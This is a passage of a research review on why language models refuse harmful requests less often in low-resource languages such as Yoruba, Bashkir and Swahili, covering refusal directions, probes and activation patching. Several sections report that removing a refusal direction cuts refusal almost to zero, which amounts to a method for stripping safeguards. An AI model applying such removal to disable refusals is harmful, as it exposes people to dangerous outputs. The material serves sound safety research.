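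A control on Llama suggests that the intervention didn't cause this large change simply by breaking the model. Removing the refusal direction cut the model's refusal rate on harmful English prompts from 99% to 2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing two other candidate directions left the refusal rate at 100% and 55% and damaged performance more. The effect is therefore specific to the refusal direction in English, but the control didn't cover the other languages.

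Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, though only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. A direction computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to other languages. It worked somewhat better on Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that a language yields a useful direction only if the model refuses in it.

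*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that transfer between English and Chinese also occurs in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which produces text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. But LLaDA's training text was mainly English, Chinese and code, so this result adds little about languages that are rare in a model's training data.

### Parallel directions and weaker separation

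Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by the similarity between refusal directions in different languages. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, and found it consistently high around the layer where they had extracted the direction. If the vectors are nearly parallel, removing the English one also removes most of the German or Thai one.

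The paper attributes the language gap to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts can point the same way in two languages but be much smaller in one. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 3. If harmless English prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 5, the model refuses most of the harmful ones. If the averages in another language are 0 and 2, the direction is still parallel to the English one, but most harmful prompts fall below the threshold.

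To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each prompt, *a* is the average distance to the other prompts in its own group and *b* is the average distance to those in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. English had the highest average on all three models. On Llama, English scored 0.50, compared with 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba.

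The German and Yoruba scores are a problem for the explanation. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful German prompts and 82.9% of harmful Yoruba ones, yet its Yoruba prompts were better separated than its German ones. The same was true on Qwen, and Yoruba scored lowest only on Gemma. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba groups are compact, which raises the score even if they lie close together. If so, the silhouette score is a poor guide to refusal. It measures separation across every dimension of the space, whereas the proposed mechanism depends on separation along one of them.

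In the toy case, harmful prompts can also miss the threshold without any loss of separation. If harmless prompts in the other language average −3 and harmful ones average 2, the difference is still 5, as in English, but every projection is 3 lower, so most harmful prompts miss the threshold. Neither the difference between the averages nor a silhouette score computed within one language would reveal this shift. Researchers would have to compare the projections themselves across languages.

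In Minionese, Ifebi and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along a refusal direction fitted to English. On Qwen, the gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The corresponding figures were 6.1 and 3.8 on Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 on Llama. The gap was near zero for the lowest-resource tier and for Swahili. They also fitted four further directions, which separated English prompts but gave gaps near zero or below it in other languages, so only the first direction seems to be shared. That sharing is less surprising because their fitting procedure favoured directions that worked across languages. They conclude that the refusal mechanism remains intact in low-resource languages but receives too little input. This fits their measurements, but they did not test it by intervening on the models.

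Their other comparison seems to contradict the parallel directions, but it used classifier weights, which aren't the same as a difference of averages. They trained classifiers to detect harmfulness in each language, and the resulting subspaces were 40 to 65 degrees from the English one even in high-resource languages and almost at right angles to it in the lowest tier. With 770 prompts and several thousand dimensions, many different weightings can separate the same two groups, so the angle partly reflects which one the training happened to find. Comparing classifiers trained on two halves of the English data would show how large an angle arises by chance.

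Wang and colleagues offer causal evidence that the position of a harmful prompt in the model's representation space affects whether the model refuses it. They computed the average difference between the representations of harmful prompts that a model had answered and those it had refused, then subtracted it from the representations of the answered prompts. Compliance with these prompts fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% in six languages. Some of these results rest on very few prompts, since Gemma had complied with only about 8 of the 572 prompts in German. The six languages did not include Yoruba, where the explanation is most needed.

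### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with three more low-resource languages on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language, and Tajik is close to Persian but written in Cyrillic. The model complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

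These baselines create a ceiling effect. Compliance in Tajik cannot rise by more than 8 points, so a small rise might mean that the direction has little influence or that it has all the influence it could have. Ivanova therefore divides the rise by the room available:

Δ = (compliance after removal − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Using the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%. The raw change is only 7.1 points, but Δ is 0.071 / 0.080, or 0.89. In Belarusian, compliance rose from 24.7% to 99.8%, so Δ is almost 1.

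The table shows compliance after removing the refusal direction, with Δ in brackets. Rows show the language the direction came from, and columns show the language of the test prompts.

| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
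| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary". The English direction worked on every target and the Belarusian one on nearly every target, although Belarusian is a low-resource language. She also states that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal on any target. This is too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, changes too large to be explained by sampling error.

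The negative values also need care because the formula magnifies any fall in compliance. Δ can never exceed 1, but with a baseline of 92% it could in principle fall to −11.5. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance with Bashkir prompts by 16 percentage points, which is a real effect, but the opposite of the expected one. The Tajik column also depends on the 8% of prompts that the model originally refused, about 46 of them, so each one changes Δ by roughly 0.02.

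Adding the English direction avoids the ceiling, because compliance that starts high has room to fall. Compliance dropped from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. Ivanova emphasises that the effect in Bashkir and Tajik was only partial, as it had been in Yoruba, but a fall of nearly 50 points still shows that the English direction can affect refusal in both languages.

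Geometric similarity predicted these effects poorly. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to it (cosine −0.01), yet removing the English direction eliminated most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it at layers 20 to 25. Both languages may therefore have a related signal at a different depth, but nobody has yet shown that intervening at those depths works better.

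Work on English supports the same conclusion. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were geometrically distinct, but adding any one of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A low cosine similarity between two languages' refusal directions therefore doesn't prove that the model uses separate mechanisms for them.

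Separation followed behaviour more closely in Ivanova's experiment than in the original. The silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking by compliance. Five languages on one model are too few to establish the pattern, especially since Yoruba scored higher than German on a smaller Qwen model.

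### How the data may favour similarity

Both experiments use translations of the same English prompts, which keeps the content constant but also carries features of the English datasets into every language. The harmful prompts are mostly short demands to write or explain something criminal, while Alpaca's instructions cover many everyday tasks. A difference between their averages can include topic and style as well as harm, and much of that topic and style survives translation. Directions could look parallel across languages partly because each one contrasts AdvBench with Alpaca. Minionese reduces this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length. Prompts written by native speakers would be a stronger test because they would not share an English source.

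Poor translation could have the opposite effect, because garbled prompts would make the Bashkir and Yoruba directions noisier and less like the English one. Wang and colleagues translated the test prompts back into English and compared their meaning with the originals on a scale where 100 is identical. Dutch scored 91 and Yoruba 72. Ivanova checked her translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and is least confident in the Bashkir ones.

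The filtering of prompts matters more. Before computing a language's direction, Wang and colleagues discarded every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score, to keep only states related to refusal. This is reasonable for finding the direction, but it means that the Yoruba direction mainly describes the Yoruba prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, which are the ones most likely to resemble English prompts internally. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the prompts that make up the language gap, which are those the model refuses in English but not in Yoruba.

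The filter may also leave very little data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a later study that uses PolyRefuse, lists 260 harmful training prompts per language. If Llama's first tokens matched its behaviour in Yoruba, only about 44 of these would pass the filter, far fewer than the 128 that Wang and colleagues describe. Their Yoruba sample may have been smaller than 128, or some compliant answers may have begun with "I" and passed the filter. If Ivanova's replication used the same filter, as it probably did, only about 20 to 30 prompts might remain in Tajik and Bashkir. An average over that few prompts could be too noisy to work even if the model had a good refusal direction in those languages. Recomputing the English direction from 20 prompts would show how much of the failure comes from sample size.

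### What a shared lever leaves open

These objections do not undermine the central causal result, because the test prompts were not filtered by refusal score and the English refusal direction worked on them in every language. The same direction therefore affects refusal across languages, but the reason the model activates it less often in some of them remains unexplained.

Removing the refusal direction cannot show why Llama fails to refuse prompts in Yoruba, because removal only affects refusals that would otherwise have happened. Llama refused about 17% of the Yoruba prompts, and removing the direction tests whether those refusals depended on it. The language gap consists of the other 83%, and whatever went wrong with those prompts, removal would have the same effect on the 17%.

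A shared refusal direction does not guarantee that safety training in one language will carry over to others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained models to prefer refusals to harmful answers, using data in 12 European languages. Training in English alone did not make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm, whereas multilingual training could improve safety without reducing general performance. A plausible explanation is that the models also had to learn to connect requests in each language to the shared direction.

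Adding the direction looks more promising as a test, because it acts on the prompts where refusal was missing. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used it as a defence. He raised the projection onto an English direction to a fixed minimum, α, whenever it fell below that level:

x′ = x + max(0, α − r̂·x) r̂

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to a length of 1. On Llama-3.1-70B, this raised refusal of harmful prompts by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. It made most of the tested models less safe in Arabic.

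The results on harmless prompts make such a gain hard to interpret. The rule raises every projection below α to the same value, whether or not the prompt is harmful. It made Llama-3-8B refuse 96 to 100% of harmless prompts, so the model had not regained any ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful Igala prompts rose by 75 percentage points, while it refused only 6% of harmless ones. When Faruna checked a sample of outputs by hand, however, most of the apparent refusals from the smaller models were statements of uncertainty about the language. Had they been genuine refusals, the Mistral-7B result would suggest that the model still had other information about which prompts were harmful. The 70-billion-parameter model's refusals were mostly genuine, but he did not measure how often it refused harmless prompts.

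Several of Faruna's figures are also hard to accept. For Llama-3-8B, he reports a baseline refusal rate of 30% in Igbo and a gain of 80 points, which add up to more than 100%. He reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts before the intervention, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply 84% for what appears to be the same model. He attributes weak results in languages with a refusal rate below 15% to a ceiling effect, but a language at 14% has 86 points left to gain. The study usefully demonstrates that an English direction can increase refusals in these languages, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

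Even a clear result would fit more than one explanation, because adding the direction could produce a refusal whether the model had misunderstood the request, missed the harm or recognised the harm without acting on it. Researchers could learn more by first measuring how far each harmful prompt's projection onto the direction falls below the level at which the model refuses in English, then checking whether this shortfall predicts which prompts the model answers. They could also shift the activations for harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts along the direction by the typical shortfall. If the model then refused only the harmful prompts, it must have kept some distinction between the two.

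The shortfall could begin before or after the model represents the request as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* finds that when refusal fails in low-resource languages, harmfulness can often still be read from the model's representations. Testing that claim requires separate measurements of harmfulness and refusal, which a single direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts cannot provide.

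## Whether the model recognises harm but fails to refuse

Researchers can use probes to measure harmfulness separately from refusal, and so find out whether a model that answers a harmful request in Swahili missed the harm or recognised it without refusing.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier whose input is h, the model's residual-stream vector at one layer and position. The most common kind, logistic regression, learns a weight for each number in the vector:

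P(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the prompt's score, which measures how far its state lies along the direction w. For a simpler probe, researchers compute w as a difference of averages instead of learning it, as they do for a refusal direction.

Accuracy is the share of prompts the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the cut-off score used to separate harmful from harmless prompts. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it needs no cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

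A high AUC means that a probe can recover the information, but the model may not use it. A vector of several thousand numbers retains many details of a prompt that don't affect the answer. For example, a probe could probably also detect whether a request mentions an animal, but refusal rarely depends on that. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information a probe recovers.

The probe may also be detecting something other than harmfulness. With 4,096 numbers per state, logistic regression can almost always fit any labelling of 400 training prompts perfectly, so only accuracy on new prompts is informative. Even on new prompts, the probe may rely on topics that tend to go with harm. A control task helps detect this. The researcher assigns arbitrary labels to topics, such as "A" for fraud and gardening and "B" for theft and cooking, and trains the same kind of probe to predict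 them. If this probe is almost as accurate as the harmfulness probe, the original result is little evidence of a signal specific to harmfulness.

A probe's training language also affects what its results show. A probe trained on Yoruba prompts can use any difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, including differences that play no part in refusal. A probe trained on English and tested on Yoruba can succeed only by using a signal the two languages share, and researchers can intervene on that signal to check whether it affects refusal in English. Success in this second test is therefore more relevant to the language gap, but failure is harder to interpret because the model might represent harm in Yoruba along a different direction.

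### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the probe's position also matters. They compared the model's state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the last of the fixed tokens that a chat system adds after the request. Leaving out the added tokens reduced refusal of AdvBench prompts from 96% to 59% on Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2-7B, which suggests that part of the refusal signal forms at those tokens.

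They then examined the model's mistakes, where its decision to refuse did not match the prompt's harmfulness. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model had answered were closer on average to refused harmful prompts than to accepted harmless ones. At the end of the added tokens, they were closer on average to the accepted harmless prompts.

To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding a harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, moved the answers for harmless requests from "No" towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but it is less conclusive about the refusal direction. Adding that direction might raise the judged harm but also make the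 word "No" more likely, which would hide the change in judgement.

This matters for the language gap because most multilingual studies examine the model's hidden state at the last token position. If the hidden states for harmful Yoruba prompts are close to those for harmless ones at that position, it may simply be because the model is about to answer both.

### Harmfulness scores in 23 languages

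In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue that models recognise harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. Ten languages each made up more than 1% of the text, seven between 0.1% and 1%, and six less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 600. Its errors overstated refusal more often than they understated it.

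| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium | Harmful refused, low | Harmless refused, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

On average, the models still refused harmful prompts in low-resource languages much more often than harmless ones, so they must have distinguished them to some extent. Qwen was an exception in Yoruba and Amharic. It refused 43.5% of the harmful prompts and 39.8% of the harmless ones in Yoruba, and about 5% of each in Amharic, so its behaviour there gives almost no sign that it recognised the harm.

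Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer reduced refusal of harmful prompts in those languages to almost zero on Qwen and below 15% on the other two models, so the direction affects refusal there. They then scored prompts in the other languages by projecting them onto the same direction. The AUC was above 0.85 for most of these languages and well above chance in all of them, including several where the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful prompts. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

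As in the earlier threshold example, such a shift can prevent refusal without making harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate, so the AUC may not change. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 3.5, and we test it on four harmful and four harmless prompts in each of three languages.

| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Harmful refused | Refused after adding 4 to every score |
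|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4, 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 of 4 | not needed |
| Shifted | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −5, −4, −3, −2 | 1 | none | 4 harmful, 0 harmless |
| Overlapping | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.72 | none | 4 harmful, 3 harmless |

In the shifted language, every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1, but the model refuses nothing. Adding 4 to each score makes it refuse all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. In the overlapping language, the harmful prompts have the same scores as in the shifted language, but the harmful prompt scores higher in only 11.5 of the 16 pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one (counting a tie as half). Adding 4 again makes the model refuse the harmful prompts, but it also refuses three harmless ones.

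Real languages seem to lie between these two cases. Aziz and colleagues found that the cut-off from high-resource languages was often badly placed for classifying low-resource prompts, especially on Qwen and Llama. Resetting it with one or two labelled examples of each kind often helped, as expected in the shifted case. Adding the direction to the model's states also restored refusal in many low-resource settings, and the lower tiers needed a larger addition to reach peak refusal. But the published curves cover only harmful prompts, so we cannot use them to tell the shifted case from the overlapping one.

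### Failures that remain after the repair

Aziz and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten directions from the high-resource languages to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. Refusal of harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. This result shows that the model's states contain usable information, but because an outside classifier made the decision, it doesn't show that the model itself was close to using that information.

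The classifier's results allow a rough estimate of how many of the original failures involved readable harm. It labelled 84.5% of the harmful low-resource prompts as harmful on Qwen, 90.6% on Gemma and 67.9% on Llama. Even if the unmodified model had failed to refuse every prompt the classifier missed, the classifier would still have labelled at least 78% of the failures as harmful on Qwen, 68% on Gemma and 52% on Llama. Failure to recognise harm could therefore account for almost half of Llama's failures but less than a quarter of Qwen's, provided the classifier really detects harmfulness.

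The models differed in whether the classifier had flagged the prompts they still answered after the repair. On Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. On Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but adding the direction still did not produce a refusal. Llama was split about evenly. The most extreme case was Amharic on Qwen, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts but the model refused only 32% after the repair. The amount added may have been too small, or the model may be unable to write a recognisable refusal in Amharic. These figures can't be used to tell which, because the judge counted garbled answers as non-refusals.

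The study's main weakness is that, like PolyRefuse, it takes harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, so a probe can partly succeed by detecting topic and style. Aziz and colleagues' classifier did better on all three models than one that used a random direction and the same calibration examples, so calibration alone does not explain the result. Ruling out topic would require a control task with arbitrary topic labels. The classifier also worked on harmful prompts from MultiJail and from IndoSafety, a set of culturally specific Indonesian prompts, with balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90 respectively on Gemma, but the harmless prompts in those tests still came from Alpaca or its translations.

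Aziz and colleagues call their direction a harmfulness direction, but they computed it at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly encode refusal. The direction may therefore be a weak refusal signal that is stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The model would still have to distinguish the prompts somewhere to produce that difference, so this interpretation also counts against a complete failure to recognise harm.

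### Matched prompts in Minionese

The matched prompts in Minionese differ only in a few words, such as "inciting violence" and "encouraging peace", so a probe cannot rely on general style to tell them apart. Ifebi and colleagues trained a probe in each language and tested it on unseen prompts. The AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in the first three resource tiers, but in Yoruba and Zulu it fell close to chance in the late layers.

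The Swahili results give the clearest sign that models can recognise harm without refusing. The AUC was high in Swahili's tier, yet harmful and harmless Swahili prompts barely differed along the refusal direction, and two models answered nearly all the harmful ones. Harm seems to be readable from the model's state, but not from the part that leads to refusal.

The evidence that the model fails to recognise harm in Yoruba and Zulu is the probe's poor performance. Ifebi and colleagues interpret the same near-zero difference in the lowest tier as confirmation that the model lost the representation of harm at an earlier stage. But as the Swahili result shows, the difference along the refusal direction can be near zero either because the model never represented the harm or because it represented the harm elsewhere in its state.

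They also classified the failure in each language and layer as a weak harm signal, an adequate harm signal with a weak refusal signal, or both signals weak. In most cases both signals were weak, and no case had an adequate harm signal with a weak refusal signal. This agrees only partly with their conclusion that harm is usually readable but falls short of a threshold. The classification also depends on a single refusal threshold of 0.95, although the English gap along the refusal direction varied widely between the models.

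The relationship between the two signals across languages was also inconsistent across models. On Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal at the end of the request tended to have a weaker refusal signal at the end of the prompt (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68), whereas the correlation on Qwen was positive (0.53). If the only problem in low-resource languages were that less harm information reached an intact refusal mechanism, the correlation should be positive on all three models.

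### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a similar conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili by a weaker route. Native speakers corrected machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that models should decline, and then rewrote each one in locally natural terms. Oppong and colleagues computed an unsafe-minus-safe vector in English, r_en, and in each language, r_L, and measured how much of the English vector the other one recovers:

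retained signal = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the retained signal was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27% for literal translations and 28% for localised prompts. Half of the 24 values were negative.

However, the safe prompts came from a safety dataset in English, a corpus of parallel sentences in Twi, and a general collection of instructions in the other three languages. Each vector therefore contains the difference between two datasets as well as any signal of harm. Suppose the harm signal is identical in English and Twi, with a length of 1, and the dataset differences have a length of 3 and are at right angles to the harm signal and to each other. Then r_en · r_L is 1 and r_en · r_en is 1 + 9 = 10, so the retained signal is 10% even though the two languages share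 the harm signal completely. The low percentages are consistent with a missing harm signal, but they do not establish that it is missing.

Oppong and colleagues also report cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between literal and localised prompts, but these mainly show that both sets differ from the safe prompts in much the same way, which could be because both are questions in the same language. Both vectors start from the same average of safe prompts. If the literal prompts lie 10 units from that average and the localised ones lie 2 units to the side of them, the cosine is already 0.98. The high cosines therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that the prompts are close in meaning and that the model encodes the concepts without passing them on to a safety mechanism.

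They measured behaviour as the probability that a model would produce one of a fixed list of refusal phrases. This probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. The measure misses refusals worded any other way, so it isn't a refusal rate. By comparison, Aziz and colleagues, using a judge, found that Llama refused 39% of harmful Swahili prompts, although these came from a different dataset.

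The native speakers' notes on the answers point more towards the models not understanding the prompts. Qwen mistook Twi for Wolof and replied in French, and Mistral answered Amharic prompts with strings that were not real words. Oppong and colleagues present a compliant Swahili answer from Mistral as proof that the model understood the request and only failed to refuse. Yet the annotator of that example wrote that the model had a "limited understanding" of the prompt. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that degraded text and the splitting of words into many tokens could distort their measurements.

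### Why the studies disagree about separation

Wang and colleagues attributed the language gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, but Aziz and colleagues later found the prompts well separated in most languages. Much of this disagreement comes from how separation was measured, because a probe ignores most of the dimensions that the silhouette score includes.

The low silhouette scores that Ivanova measured in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba are compatible with a probe being able to detect harm from the model's states. Suppose each state has 4,000 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that harm raises the average of one of them by 2. Two harmful prompts, or two harmless ones, are then typically √8,000 ≈ 89.44 units apart, while a harmful and a harmless prompt are √8,004 ≈ 89.47 apart. The silhouette score is about 0.0002, which suggests complete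 overlap, but a probe that uses only the number changed by harm has an AUC of 0.92.

Plots can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova both plotted the states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. If prompts vary more by topic or length than by harmfulness, harmful and harmless prompts will overlap in the plot even if a third direction separates them. These measurements also come from the end of the prompt. If that position mostly encodes refusal, poor separation there is partly just another measure of the model's failure to refuse.

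The measures don't explain the conflict over Yoruba, since both sides used trained directions or probes and tested both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Aziz and colleagues separated harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts with a direction from high-resource languages, while Ifebi and colleagues came close to chance in late layers with a probe trained on Yoruba itself, which should be the easier task. Layers may be part of the reason, because Aziz and colleagues used earlier ones (layer 10 of 32 on Llama and layer 15 of 28 on Qwen). The prompts seem at least as important, because a model that recognises only the general topic of a Yoruba request could separate AdvBench from Alpaca, but not the paired sentences in Minionese, which differ in whether they call for violence or peace. Testing the high-resource direction on the Minionese pairs at the middle layers would show how much each difference contributes.

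The evidence that a model recognises harm but fails to refuse is therefore strongest in languages it partly knows, such as Swahili, where probes can detect harm even with matched prompts. For Yoruba and Zulu, it is at least as plausible that the model only partly understands the prompt or doesn't recognise the harm. The answers in Twi, and those from Qwen and Mistral in Amharic, suggest that the models simply don't understand the prompts. All the probes use states from before the first word of the answer, so they can't test whether a refusal signal fades as the model answers.

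Zhao and colleagues' harm question could help to separate the remaining explanations. A researcher could give the model a Yoruba request, ask in English whether it could cause harm, and repeat the test with a matched harmless request as a control. If the model answered correctly for both but still complied with the harmful request, it would be able to use the information about harm to answer the question, but would not be using it to refuse. If it could not tell the two requests apart, a stronger refusal signal would only make it refuse both.

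## Neurons, attention heads and experts tied to safety in several languages

Researchers compute probes and directions from the residual stream, which holds the combined output of every component up to a given layer. These methods show what information is present, but not which neurons or attention heads put it there. Other studies look for the individual components that contribute to refusal and test whether the same ones matter in every language. If a component that produces refusals in English stayed inactive on harmful Yoruba prompts, that would help locate where the model's processing of the two languages diverges.

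### Selecting components and testing the selection

In most of these studies, researchers run the model on unsafe and safe prompts, score every component by how much more active or influential it is on the unsafe ones, and keep the top few per cent. This alone establishes only a correlation, because a neuron may respond to the topic or style of the unsafe prompts without affecting refusal.

Researchers test whether the selected components matter by intervening on them. Masking a component, by setting its output to zero, shows whether existing refusals depend on it. Patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another, which shows how much of the difference between the two outcomes it accounts for. Researchers can also retrain only the selected components. If the retraining succeeds, it shows that changing these components can produce refusals, but they may have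 had nothing to do with the original failure.

### Activation patching and its cheaper approximation

Suppose a model refuses an English request but answers the Yoruba translation. To use activation patching, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the English prompt and record each component's activity at the fixed tokens after the request, which are the same in both prompts.
2. Run the Yoruba prompt and measure the target, such as the log-probability of refusal minus that of compliance.
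3. Run the Yoruba prompt again, but replace one component's activity with the recorded English value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how much the target has changed, then repeat for the next component.

If *a* is the component's activity on the Yoruba prompt, δ is the difference between its English and Yoruba activity, and M is the target, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

For example, if the target is 3 in English, −1 in Yoruba and 1 after patching, the component restores half of the difference. The researcher can also patch from Yoruba into English to see whether the English refusal depends on the component. The two tests can disagree if either of two heads is enough to produce a refusal. Patching one of them into the Yoruba run then restores the refusal, but disrupting one of them in the English run leaves the refusal in place.

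Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons, so patching each neuron would take almost half a million runs per prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients:

estimated Δ = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching is gradient times input with a second prompt in place of the blank baseline, and saturation distorts it too. In the earlier example, 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises by 0.993 from x = 0 to x = 1, but the method estimates a change of 5 in that direction and only −0.034 in reverse. If refusal is saturated in English and absent in Yoruba, attribution patching could greatly exaggerate a component's importance in one direction and miss it in the other.

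The errors are also large in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the estimates with exact effects and finds a weak match (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. *AtP* (2024) finds that the method misses important components because gradients are a poor guide when attention is saturated, and because positive and negative effects can cancel out. It corrects for both problems and suggests patching random groups of low-scoring components to check what the estimates missed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the curvature of the target, which takes one further calculation to estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) combines the estimates with exact patching of a few components. For the language gap, attribution patching is therefore best used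 to shortlist components, which the researcher can then patch exactly.

### Attention heads chosen for each language

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) used activation patching to select attention heads in 12 languages, but on ordinary tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word, rather than on harmful requests. The researchers shuffled the answers in each prompt's several worked examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. For each language, the heads with the largest effects are those that help the model do such tasks.

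To make the model safer, they compared its weights with those of a copy trained on harmful answers and subtracted the difference from the selected heads' output weights. They report that this cut the attack success rate on MultiJail by 40–60% in high-resource languages, 30–50% in medium-resource ones and 15–30% in low-resource ones. A second version used only heads that ranked highly in at least three quarters of the languages. It lowered Llama's attack success rate from 52% to 22% in Tamil, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. On the study's own test set, it made Phi-3.5-mini less safe in five of the 12 languages.

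The selected heads are less specific to each language than the term "language-specific" suggests. In an eight-billion-parameter model, Banerjee and colleagues select half of the heads, or about 512 of 1,024. Two sets of that size chosen at random would share 256 heads on average. The researchers compare their method with other repair methods but not with the same repair applied to random heads, so the choice of heads may have contributed little to the results.

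The measurements also pose problems for a study of the language gap. According to the text, baseline attack success rates in low-resource languages are often above 60%, but the highest in the table for the shared-head version is 52%. In the same table, unmodified Mistral has a rate of 35% in English and 5% in Telugu.

### Safety neurons shared between languages

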